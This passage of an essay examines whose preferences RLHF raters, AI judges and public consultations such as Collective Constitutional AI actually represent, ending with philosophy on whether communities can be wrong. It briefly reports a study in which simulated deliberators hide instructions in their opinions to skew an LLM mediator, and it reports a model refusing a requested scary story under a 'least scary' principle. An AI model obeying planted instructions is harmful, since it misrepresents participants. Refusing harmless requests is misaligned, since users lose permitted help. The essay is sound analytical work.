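Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply the idea to training, using the method by which organisers of citizens' assemblies pick members by lot. A program finds panels of raters that meet quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. It then sets up a lottery among those panels that gives the raters least likely to be chosen as good a chance as possible. The developer can draw one panel and train only on its judgments. It can also keep everyone's judgments and weight each rater by her chance of selection, which gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels in the lottery.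 Both versions average each rater's comparisons before combining them, so that people who made more comparisons don't get more influence.

They tested this on PRISM's raters, with quotas based on US adults, and trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They judged the results against 75 principles that an earlier project had collected from a representative US panel. The models trained on a single panel's judgments ranked first, and the weighted pool did better than the unweighted one. This is encouraging evidence that a pool's composition affects what a model learns, although larger commercial models might respond differently.

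### What weights cannot correct

In the climbing example, one Y rater who changed her mind would move the weighted result by 2.5 points, four times as much as an X rater would. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 100 raters provide only as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The problem grows as the groups get smaller. If 10 percent of the population is over 65 but only two of the 100 raters are, each of those two has to count as five raters. If the pool has nobody over 65, as in the InstructGPT survey, weighting cannot supply the missing opinions.

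Sana and colleagues also faced this limit, since the largest panel that met all their quotas had 145 of PRISM's 1,500 participants. Each quota covered a single trait, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but no women over 65.

Weighting assumes that the Y raters resemble the members of Y who are not in the pool. Crowdworkers may have more free time, less money or more interest in technology than other people. If 50 percent of all members of Y would approve, the population's true rate is 60 percent, and the raw figure of 62 is closer to it than the weighted figure of 50. Sana and colleagues' panels matched US adults on seven traits, but some of their members took part from outside the US. A British widow could fill a place meant for an American one, and she might judge a condolence letter in much the same way but perhaps not an answer about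 guns.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from the answers raters saw to new answers, from the prompts used to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population, though demographic weights help only with the last of these.

The developer also has to choose the population. In the climbing example, the approval rate is 30 percent plus 40 percent of X's share of that population, so which side has a majority can depend on the developer's choice.

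| Population | Share who belong to X | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's users | 80% | 62% |
| The country's adults | 50% | 50% |
| People whom climbing accidents affect, such as rescuers and families | 25% | 40% |

Each of these groups has some claim to be counted. Users have to live with the assistant's answers, and a company can reasonably design a product for its customers. Citizens have a better claim if the target will serve as a public standard. The rescuers bear some of the risk without getting the benefit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says that the raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving a minority's raters extra weight on texts that particularly affect it. But a statistician can't calculate who ought to count, so someone has to decide that before she can work out the weights.

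### Raters who follow instructions

As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, raters often apply a standard rather than state their own preferences. PRISM's ratings come closer to personal opinions, because Kirk and colleagues gave their raters no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Developers usually give raters much more direction.

OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to work out what the user wanted from each prompt and to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters were told to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for a dangerous diet plan, and one answer provides it while another explains the risks and declines. A conscientious rater might rank the first answer higher for the training data and the second higher in the final evaluations, even if her own opinion of the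 diet stayed the same.

The evaluation instructions also told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A single label can therefore combine the company's rule, a guess about what the customer wanted, and the rater's own preference. The guess is often hard because the raters couldn't see how the customer meant to use the answer.

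The make-up of the rater pool matters less where the instructions are clear, just as a referee's nationality shouldn't affect whether a player is offside. If raters from every background give the same label, the reason may be that the instructions are clear, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that people everywhere want what the instructions reward. The make-up matters more where the instructions leave room for discretion, which probably includes many of the cases that people argue about.

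Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice, after the choice of raters. In 2023, they knew of no public research into its effects. A developer could measure them by giving different instructions to two random halves of its rater pool. If the two halves' judgments differed more than those of old and young raters do, rewriting the instructions would change the judgments more than replacing the raters would.

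A rater can apply a rule faithfully without endorsing it. For example, a climber hired as a rater might mark down every answer without a warning because the instructions require warnings, even though she wishes her own assistant would stop giving them. Counting her labels as votes for warnings would record the opposite of her opinion. Recruiting more climbers wouldn't help, because they would follow the same instructions.

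### When an AI model does the rating

In Constitutional AI and similar methods, a language model compares the answers. People still influence the result, because they wrote the text that model learned from and the principles it applies, and they may have rated its earlier answers. But none of them compared the answers used to train the new model.

AI judges seem to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested three models on English prompts with no objectively correct answer, and each model agreed with the human choice about 70 percent of the time. Human raters agreed with each other at similar rates in the projects that Casper and colleagues collected, though on different material.

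When a single AI judge supplies all the judgments, its habits run through the whole dataset, whereas the habits of forty human contractors partly cancel out. All three models tested favoured whichever answer came second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. A developer can correct for this by showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders.

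Differences between human and model preferences are harder to correct. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* cites a 2024 comparison in which people were less sensitive to errors and favored answers that shared their stance, while advanced models' judgments put more emphasis on correctness and harmlessness. A developer might prefer the model's judgment about dates and sums. It might even prefer the model's judgment about climbing, but then it could no longer say that the resulting warnings are what people want.

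An AI judge can also remove disagreement from the data. If it always gives the same verdict on the same pair, an answer that 73 of 100 people prefer will win every time. Demographic weights can't restore the preferences of the other 27, because there are no raters to weight. The developer could instead ask the judge to answer as a member of a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models moved a little closer to the group they were imitating, but the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups remained. Newer models may imitate groups better, but the developer would need to ask members of those groups to find out.

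Data that a developer labels as human may still contain some AI judgments. Casper and colleagues reported in 2023 that workers were increasingly passing tasks to chatbots. When a rater does this, the dataset pairs her age and nationality with a choice that a model made.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish some of the documents they train toward, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These give an idea of which answers a company wants, but not who compared the answers or how often those people disagreed.

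There is much less public information about raters. Besides OpenAI's surveys, Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 report that 68 percent of the raters Anthropic hired were white, from an initial pool that was 82 percent white. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that OpenAI disclosed few details of how it collected feedback, beyond general information about the early stages. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* criticises the companies that supply the workers for their lack of transparency. Sana and colleagues observed in 2026 that public datasets rarely include demographic information as detailed as PRISM's.

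*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is more optimistic about ordinary users, because by January 2024 people in 193 countries could send OpenAI feedback, which could widen the range of views. But users who press a feedback button are self-selected, and the number of countries doesn't show how many people responded in each or how much their responses affected training.

An outsider assessing a claim that a model reflects what people prefer would need to know at least which population the developer had in mind, how it chose and weighted the raters, what it told them to do, and what share of the judgments came from AI models. They could then check whether the raters resembled that population and represented its main views.

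She still wouldn't have found any authority to speak for that population. Kirk and colleagues call participation in such projects "thin", partly because raters don't usually share in the profits. They write that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". Raters are asked for their judgments, but they usually can't insist that a developer act on them. Some developers have gone further and recruited members of the public to help choose the principles.

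## Whether public consultation produces a view the public endorses

Raters compare two answers without seeing the rule that their choices will help to make. A public consultation asks people how a model should behave, so it could in principle produce a target that they have read and would defend. Anthropic and OpenAI have each consulted about a thousand people. In both cases, staff did substantial work to turn the public's answers into the final text.

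### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited members of the public to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) how they turned the replies into a constitution and trained a model on it. They believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

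A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people who hadn't done so gave confused suggestions in pilots. Huang and colleagues assumed that this filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But reading about a technology and discussing it is a stricter test than having heard of one product, so the filter probably excluded many people whom the rules would also affect.

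The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each. According to the instructions, they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

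The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria the two organisations had set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution can't fulfil. For example, it rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. It also tidied the wording of some statements. Moderation left 275 statements, about a quarter of the original number.

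Four researchers, two from each organisation, then turned these statements into a constitution. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose 86 percent of each group agrees with a statement. It scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. Another statement has the support of everyone in the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one, so it scores only 0.70. The cutoff was about 0.72, so the first statement gets in and the second doesn't, even though about 89 percent of all participants agree with the second. (In the raw data, the groups had 708 and 386 members.)

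*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The rule was stricter than an ordinary majority, because a statement needed the support of about 72 percent of each group to pass. But the participants didn't choose this rule, and nobody asked those who lost whether they accepted the result.

The researchers accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. If that constitution had contained more ideas, they would have accepted more of the public's statements.

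They then merged statements that overlapped and rewrote everything in the form that Constitutional AI uses.

| What participants voted on | What the researchers did | Text used in training |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should never control humans" and two similar statements | Merged and reworded them | "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." |
| "AI should be law-abiding" and "The AI should never override the law" | Merged and reworded them | "Choose the response that is as law abiding as possible." |
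| "AI should be respectful" | Reworded it | "Choose the response that is most respectful." |
| One statement putting the common good above individual rights, and another putting liberty above collective welfare | Left both out, because the groups disagreed about them | None |

Participants voted for a rule that an AI should *never* control humans, but the rewording turned it into an instruction to choose the better of two answers. If both answers are controlling, the model is still trained to prefer one of them.

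Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the researchers debated whether to merge duplicate ideas. Keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, since an idea that many people had suggested would have appeared many times. The researchers merged them partly because they didn't know how training would work with a long, repetitive constitution, and they weren't sure this was the right choice.

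The researchers had also written 21 statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. At least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution, alone or merged with others, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, because only the first few voters were likely to see them more often than other statements. People did vote for the examples, and might have suggested something similar anyway. But a few of the public's principles are company policy that the public approved but did not propose.

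### What the participants' model did

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's and the other used Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But on the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used to compare models with Americans, the public model matched people's answers less well across the political spectrum, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which the public's principles about impartiality would encourage. If so, the principles people chose made the model resemble them less, and a developer who measured only resemblance would have counted this as a failure.

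Other results are harder to trace to anything the participants wanted. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes a principle that favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model told one. Some people who supported the principle may have been thinking of threats and had no objection to scary stories. The consultation didn't include examples of model behaviour, so they couldn't see how a model would apply the principle. Huang and colleagues suggest adding such examples in future.

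Participants also did not decide what should happen when principles conflict. One principle favours conversation "without filter" and another favours the least harmful response, and the researchers left the trade-off to the models. They did intervene when early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for being harmful. They sensibly gave the harmlessness data less weight, but this also affected how cautious the models were, and no participant had voted on that change.

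Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle. Neither Anthropic's account nor the later paper describes a step in which participants approved the 75 principles. Researchers wrote the constitution from statements that about a thousand Americans supported, so the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* overstates the public's role when it presents the idea as a constitution "collectively designed by the public". Huang and colleagues try to avoid claiming that the participants' input represents the will of the US public.

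### OpenAI's thousand reviewers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Without having read the Model Spec, they each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

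OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a language model rank the same answers according to the document. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's summary, that people "largely agree with the Spec", goes further than the evidence. Two people might both prefer a frank answer about solo climbing, one because she thinks adults should take their own risks and the other because he finds warnings badly written. Neither has accepted the rule that leads to the same answer. The 80 percent figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI had previously trained that model on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

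The company used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model searched the disagreements for patterns, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

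OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. They considered the company's safety policy, its product plans, and risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were least likely to adopt changes to the rules with the most authority. OpenAI reported the revisions to the document, but didn't report training a model on them to see what difference they made.

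OpenAI says that it did not check with participants whether they approved of the final proposals. It adds that it would need to go back to them to find out whether a general rule matches their judgments about particular conversations. Participants also judged each answer in isolation. Someone who ranked an erotic story first, for example, had not considered how a policy of writing such stories might affect children.

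### Recording a view and forming one

Both consultations mostly recorded what people thought when they arrived. Advocates of deliberation argue that this is not the purpose of consultation. Most people have never considered whether an assistant should help with a legal but dangerous hobby, so their survey answers are quick reactions to the wording of the question. If they hear from climbers and rescue teams, argue about it and change their minds, they may reach a position that did not exist beforehand. On this view, they have formed a collective will, whereas a poll could have recorded only the individual opinions they started with.

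Revel and Pénigaud compare methods of consultation by two criteria. The *mirror criterion* requires that people can recognise themselves in the result. The *reflective criterion* requires that they have considered what they want in the light of other people's conflicting values. An ordinary poll is meant to meet the first criterion but does little to meet the second. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a representative sample answers questions, learns about the subject, discusses it in small groups and answers again. This allows for reflection, but the organisers still choose the options. Polis lets participants propose options but requires little reflection. The Collective Constitutional AI participants voted without discussion, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced "a more reflective public voice".

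The "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues tested in 2024, uses a language model to help groups find common ground on policy questions. Participants write their opinions, and the model drafts several statements for the whole group. As Revel and Pénigaud describe it, the system then predicts how each person would rate the drafts and uses the predictions to choose among them. Participants criticise the chosen statement and the model revises it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators.

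The Habermas Machine is better than the two developers' consultations at showing whether people endorse the result, because participants see the group's statement and respond to it. But a person can prefer one statement to another while disagreeing with both, and a statement can win wide approval by being vague.

It was a system for drafting statements. To use one of those statements as a training target, developers would still have to translate it into training data, and someone could try to manipulate the drafting. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK to simulate people who hide instructions to the model in their written opinions. Such instructions, which a human mediator would probably not follow, can exaggerate one side's support or suppress the other's.

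Revel and Pénigaud deny that a public has one will waiting to be uncovered, so they compare any representation of the public will to a compass, which suggests a direction, rather than to a surveyor's marker, which fixes a point. Their account allows deliberation to help people form views, but it also means a different procedure might have helped the same people form different ones.

### What a few hundred people can decide for everyone else

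Even if deliberation gives the participants a shared view, the public doesn't necessarily share it. Suppose 300 people discuss solo climbing for a weekend. Beforehand, 60 percent want an assistant to give warnings, and afterwards 40 percent do. The organisers have found out what 300 unusually well-informed people think. The rest of the country hasn't heard the arguments, and most of it may still want warnings. The more the discussion changes participants' views, the less representative of the public they become.

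According to Revel and Pénigaud, Fishkin holds that the result of deliberation shows what the public *would* think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. That may be true and useful, but, like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, it doesn't commit the public to that view. Deliberation does at least test its predictions on real people, whose reasons anyone can read.

A developer that recruits 300 people can't give them authority over other people that it doesn't have itself. Twelve jurors can send someone to prison because the law gives juries that power, and the defendant can appeal. Governments often treat citizens' assemblies as advisers. In 2004, an assembly of randomly selected citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. Its members had learned a great deal and agreed almost unanimously, but the province didn't treat their agreement as everyone's and held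 a referendum the following year. About 58 percent of voters supported the new system, which failed because the government had required 60 percent.

A company can avoid the objection by claiming only that it consulted some people, learned from them and made its own decision. Huang and colleagues say roughly this, and they accept that US adults can't speak for everyone their technology affects. However, a default setting still applies to people who had no say in it. If a company applied the "least scary" principle worldwide, a teenager in Nairobi who wanted a ghost story would also be refused.

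The participants also had no influence over most of the important decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list decisions about an AI system that people could make collectively, starting with whether to build it for a given purpose at all and including the choice of data, the labelling process and the training objective. They also think the public should help decide how much weight each group's preferences get, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. The 1,002 Americans could propose rules for a chatbot, but the researchers had already decided which public to consult and what kind of suggestion counted as a rule.

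### AI agents in place of the public

Deliberation is slow, and few people have time to study every question about AI. Some researchers have therefore proposed that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, built agents that each interview one person about a policy question and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts the policy and revises it as the discussion continues.

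The researchers first tested the system on invented people, whose life stories a language model wrote based on US demographics. These people's agents held 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. To produce lasting disagreement, the researchers had to give the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities.

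In 5,947 budget discussions, invented people got a result closer to their own preferences if they told their AI agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than four other companies' models. A person with a weaker case could therefore gain influence through a wordier agent, as she might by talking the most in a meeting.

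The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each took part in three versions of the process. In one, they themselves joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 respectively, and considered the first two about equally fair. Some complained that they had no control over the discussion, and one felt that her agent "was steamrolled".

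People generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking in person. They may have preferred it because they wanted to be able to change their minds. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of this change may be the ordinary variation from asking the same question twice, but the larger change when they joined fits the idea that people learn more from arguments they take part in.

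Gudiño-Rosero extends the idea by building "digital twins" that predict a citizen's opinions on policies she has never evaluated. He trained language models on choices that Brazilian volunteers made among 67 proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than simply assuming that everyone agrees with the candidate on their side of politics. They also improved estimates of what the whole sample preferred. This is good evidence that such models can help with polling, but predicting that someone will endorse a policy doesn't mean she has endorsed it.

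Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the results. The participants would be invented people, who can't endorse anything. If a user objected to a policy they had approved, none of them could answer for it. The model that simulated them could generate a defence on their behalf, but the operator could get a different one by running it again with slightly different life stories. Only the developer that ran the simulation could answer for its outcome.

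A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might have a mind and hold views, but it would then be endorsing the policy for itself. Its endorsement would not commit the person whose data the developer used.

An agent that speaks for a real person is different, because that person can authorise it. A shareholder who appoints a proxy for the annual meeting is committed to the votes the proxy casts within her instructions, even on a motion she never read. An AI agent could commit a person in the same way, within her instructions, if she knew what she was authorising and could withdraw her permission. A short interview about budget priorities would not authorise an agent to accept a whole constitution on her behalf.

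### Could anyone have said no?

To judge whether participants endorse what a consultation produced, it helps to know whether they saw the final target, whether they could reject it, and whether people who hadn't taken part could contest it. The number of participants is weak evidence by comparison.

| | Did participants see the final text? | Could they reject it? | Could others contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
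| Collective Constitutional AI | No such step reported | No | They can check the published votes and code, but have no formal way to change the result |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | No | No | They can criticise the published Model Spec and send feedback, but staff decide |
| Habermas Machine | Yes | They could criticise drafts and rate statements, but a low rating was not a veto | The statements were experimental and governed nobody else |

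Someone who hasn't seen a text can't endorse it, though she may endorse many of the ideas in it. She also needs some power to reject the text, which she lacks if the developer will use it whatever she says. Participants could hold this power as a group, by voting on the whole text under a rule they had accepted in advance. Those who lost the vote could then recognise the result as the group's decision.

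Such a vote would commit only the participants. A way to contest the target gives outsiders somewhere to take their objections and requires the developer to answer them, but it doesn't mean outsiders endorse the target. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec since the first version, so outside criticism has some effect. Critics still can't tell in advance which objections would change a rule.

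Voters can remove the legislators who made the traffic laws, and drivers can challenge those laws in court. Neither the 1,002 Americans nor OpenAI's reviewers had comparable power over the people who edited their answers. Traffic laws therefore don't show that the standard above is too demanding, even though hardly anyone has voted on them or read them all.

Adding a vote to the 2023 experiment would not have been very difficult. The researchers could have sent the 75 principles back to the participants with examples of the trained model's behaviour, including its refusal to tell a ghost story. If too few approved, the researchers could have revised the text and tried again. Reading 75 principles is tedious, so each person might have reviewed only a few and the behaviour they produced. The company could have kept a veto for safety, provided it told participants beforehand and published its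 reasons for each veto. If participants rejected a text and the company trained on it anyway, the company would have to present the text as its own.

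## Whether a whole community can be wrong

Even if Anthropic had sent the 75 principles back to the 1,002 participants and all of them had endorsed the text, it could still have contained a mistake, such as a principle based on a false belief about what calms a frightened person. On Wright's 1980 account, this would be a mistake only if further checking would lead the community to correct it. His critics think a community could be wrong even if it never corrected itself, though they disagree about what should replace his account.

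### McDowell's objection

John McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, starts from the ordinary thought that learning a word is a little like signing a contract. Someone who has learned "blue" is committed to calling some things blue and not others, including things she has yet to see. Suppose an earthquake destroys a sealed tomb before anyone looks inside. Most people would say that its walls either were or weren't blue. If so, there was a correct answer about whether to call them blue, even though nobody could ever judge them. Correct use would then be ratification-independent, meaning that it doesn't depend on the community's endorsement, and this conflicts with Wright's account.

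Wright says that a community's agreement has no standard to meet. McDowell argues that we then lose more than the idea that a whole community can be wrong, because individual speakers can't be mistaken either. Someone who calls a blue wall green is out of line with other speakers, but that alone doesn't make her mistaken, just as a starling makes no error by leaving its flock. The other speakers only respond alike, and if they tell her she is wrong, that is one more response they share. McDowell concludes that the account describes people whose noises match, and that nothing we would recognise as meaning remains.

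A defender of Wright could answer that a standard doesn't need a standard of its own. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar near Paris defined the metre. Rulers could be checked against the bar, which couldn't itself be the wrong length. But the comparison helps Wright less than it seems to, because people could use the bar only if they already knew how to measure, which a person can do well or badly. If every norm rests on agreement, so does the norm for comparing one speaker's use of a word with everyone else's.

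McDowell thinks Wright reached this position by assuming that anyone who follows a rule must first interpret it. Since any interpretation can be interpreted in different ways, the assumption leaves only two ways to end the regress. Either a mysterious pattern fixes every case in advance, or there is a level at which people merely react and no norms apply. McDowell rejects the assumption. A trained speaker can see a wall, say "blue" without interpreting anything, and still be following a rule, because she is taking part in a custom. The community that trained her in the custom doesn't decide what colour the wall is.

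This explains what the community contributes, but it doesn't explain how a custom could extend to a tomb that nobody entered. McDowell thinks the demand for such an explanation comes from the assumption he has rejected. Wright later moved toward a similar refusal to explain, although he found it uncomfortable.

### A greeting and the mass of the universe

Brandom agreed that the 1980 account loses something essential, but thought it fitted some norms well. In *Making It Explicit*, he says that if the members of a tribe treat a certain gesture as their proper greeting, then it is, and it makes no sense to suppose that they are all wrong. His contrasting example is whether the universe has enough mass to collapse eventually under its own gravity. Everyone could agree about that forever and still be wrong, because the answer depends on the mass.

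A visitor who tells a tribe that its real greeting is a bow has misunderstood what a greeting is, because a tribe's greeting is whatever its members agree to use as one. An astronomer who tells everyone that they have an object's mass wrong may lack evidence, but her claim makes sense even if nobody agrees with it yet.

The tribe's authority over its greeting is also narrow. Its members can be wrong about whether their ancestors used the same gesture, or whether it ever spreads disease. Brandom denies that communities literally assess anything, so the tribe's acceptance of the gesture has to consist in what its members do. They return it, correct children who get it wrong, and take offence when someone withholds it.

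Brandom thought that using concepts is generally more like the case of the universe than the case of the greeting. For example, someone who says that a coin is pure copper commits herself to its melting at about 1,085 degrees Celsius, even if no one has ever measured this. People gave the word "copper" its consequences by holding one another to what they said, but they didn't choose the temperature at which copper melts.

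### Error without an outside judge

Brandom therefore has to explain how norms can come from people's attitudes even though all those people can be wrong about what the norms require. His explanation, in chapter 8 of *Making It Explicit*, relies on how one person reports what another believes.

Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, presents Brandom's example of two police officers. A Constable sees a man hurrying through a dark courtyard and takes him to be a fugitive who is passing through the village. The Inspector thinks the man was the Croaker, a harmless villager whom the Constable knows well. The Inspector can report the Constable's belief in two ways:

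- The Constable believes that the man in the courtyard is the fugitive.
- The Constable believes of the Croaker that he is the fugitive.

The Constable would accept the first report and be astonished by the second. The first, which philosophers call *de dicto*, gives the belief as he would put it. The second, called *de re*, identifies the man the Inspector thinks the belief is about, and therefore what would make it true or false. The Inspector uses both to distinguish what the Constable believes from what is true.

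The Inspector makes this distinction from his own point of view. The Constable can make it too, by saying that the Inspector believes of a dangerous fugitive that he is the harmless Croaker. Each of them distinguishes between being correct and seeming correct to the other, but they disagree about which beliefs are correct. *Brandom's Pragmatist Inferentialism and the Problem of Objectivity* (Reichard, 2010) discusses a passage in which Brandom says that all perspectives share "the structure, not the content" of this distinction.

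A community's shared view has no special privilege. If a whole village mistakes some poisonous mushrooms for chanterelles, a newcomer can report that the mushrooms are poisonous and that everyone there believes they are safe. If the mushrooms contained a lethal toxin, "these are safe" would be false, but "everyone here believes that these are safe" could still be true. The two sentences therefore mean different things, and the villagers can understand this without a newcomer and without knowing which of their beliefs are false. If someone disagrees with the village, neither side is automatically right, so both have to give reasons and assess each other's.

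### Is the form of objectivity enough?

Reichard objects that each person could apply this distinction to everybody except herself. The Inspector might treat her own beliefs as the facts and judge the Constable's by them. She would then know that he can be wrong, without realising that she can be too.

Brandom offers an argument to close this gap. The Inspector can consistently say both that the Constable believes the man is the fugitive and that the Constable believes she thinks otherwise. Brandom concludes that the man's being the fugitive is different from her believing that he is, and that she can come to see her own beliefs as the Constable sees them. Reichard replies that this doesn't follow. The claim that the man is the fugitive appears here only as something the Constable believes, so the Inspector has learned about another of his beliefs and can still judge it by her own. Reichard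 adds that if Brandom's argument relies on the idea that nobody understands the word "belief" without knowing that beliefs can be false, it assumes what he promised to explain.

Brandom never claimed to provide more than a form. Replying to Habermas, he accepted that there was "clearly lots of room for dispute" about whether this was enough objectivity for, say, the mature sciences. But his account also includes perception and action, which are missing from Reichard's summary, where only other assertions can entitle someone to a claim. Suppose the Inspector visits the Croaker and finds he has been in bed with a broken leg all week. She now has two commitments that can't both be right, and nobody had to correct her. After a few experiences like this, she has good reason to think some of her present beliefs are false.

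Reichard considers a related reply, that people learn the difference between belief and truth by changing their minds. He answers that a speaker persuasive enough to convince everyone would never have to change his own mind. That speaker could still be wrong, since he might convince everyone that a mushroom is safe and then be poisoned by eating it.

Brandom also denies that he brings in independent facts to rescue a failed social account. He argues that people give facts authority over what they say, and that the practice of making and challenging claims explains what this authority is.

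Wu argues that the conflict is deeper, because Brandom can't hold both that attitudes create normative statuses and that everyone's attitudes could be wrong. Brandom might reply with the example of a bet on a race. Two people make the bet binding by treating it as binding, but the race determines who has won, even if they both misread the result. This reply works less well for the commitments themselves, because it isn't clear that the loser would still owe the money if everyone treated the bet as void.

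Kiryushchenko (2016) says it is generally agreed that Brandom's and McDowell's accounts of objective norms both leave problems unsolved. Brandom's account didn't convince Wright either. *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content* (2010), which Wright wrote with Bob Hale, favours a more orthodox approach that explains meaning by the conditions under which people may assert something. Wright had already described one version of truth along these lines in *Truth and Objectivity*. A statement is *superassertible* if some investigation would justify it and no further investigation, however thorough, would undo the justification.

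If truth is superassertibility, a whole community can complete its usual checks and still be wrong, because a better investigation might overturn its verdict. But it can't be wrong in a way that no investigation could reveal. McDowell and Brandom would allow for such errors too, but the disagreement matters little in practice to a developer, who can only correct mistakes that somebody could discover.

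### Politeness, facts and permissions

These philosophers were not writing about AI, but their contrast between greetings and the mass of the universe helps sort raters' judgments.

| Kind of judgment | Example | Could the whole community be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and format | A condolence letter shouldn't open with a joke | Hardly, once its members have thought about it |
| Factual accuracy | Stress causes most stomach ulcers | Yes |
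| Moral permissibility | An assistant may help a parent read a teenager's private messages | Philosophers disagree |

Politeness is most like the case of the greeting. If people in a society agree on reflection that a condolence letter shouldn't open with a joke, then opening with one is bad manners there.

Judgments about format often include a factual question. Readers know best whether they like bullet points, but a test might show that they remember less when they read them. Manners can also raise a moral question. In the segregated American South, white people commonly addressed grown black men as "boy". This was a convention among white speakers, but their agreement didn't make it respectful.

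Careful experts can all be wrong about a factual question. For much of the 20th century, doctors commonly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium, and doctors came to accept that it was a major cause. A training target based on the judgments of every specialist in 1975 would have captured the profession's view accurately and still been wrong. Recruiting a more representative group of specialists wouldn't have helped, because the missing evidence had to come from studying patients.

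A single comparison can mix all three kinds of judgment. An answer to the parent might be polite, misstate privacy law, and help with something the parent ought not to do. If a rater prefers it, the data used to train the reward model records the choice but not which quality led to it. A developer could ask about each quality separately, check the legal claim against the statute, and rely on raters mainly for tone, but this wouldn't settle whether helping the parent was right.

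### Could everyone be wrong about what is permissible?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They often appeal to cases like slavery, which many ancient societies accepted. It is natural to say that the first people to condemn slavery in those societies were right all along. But if "permissible" just meant "accepted by the community", they would have been wrong by definition until enough others agreed with them.

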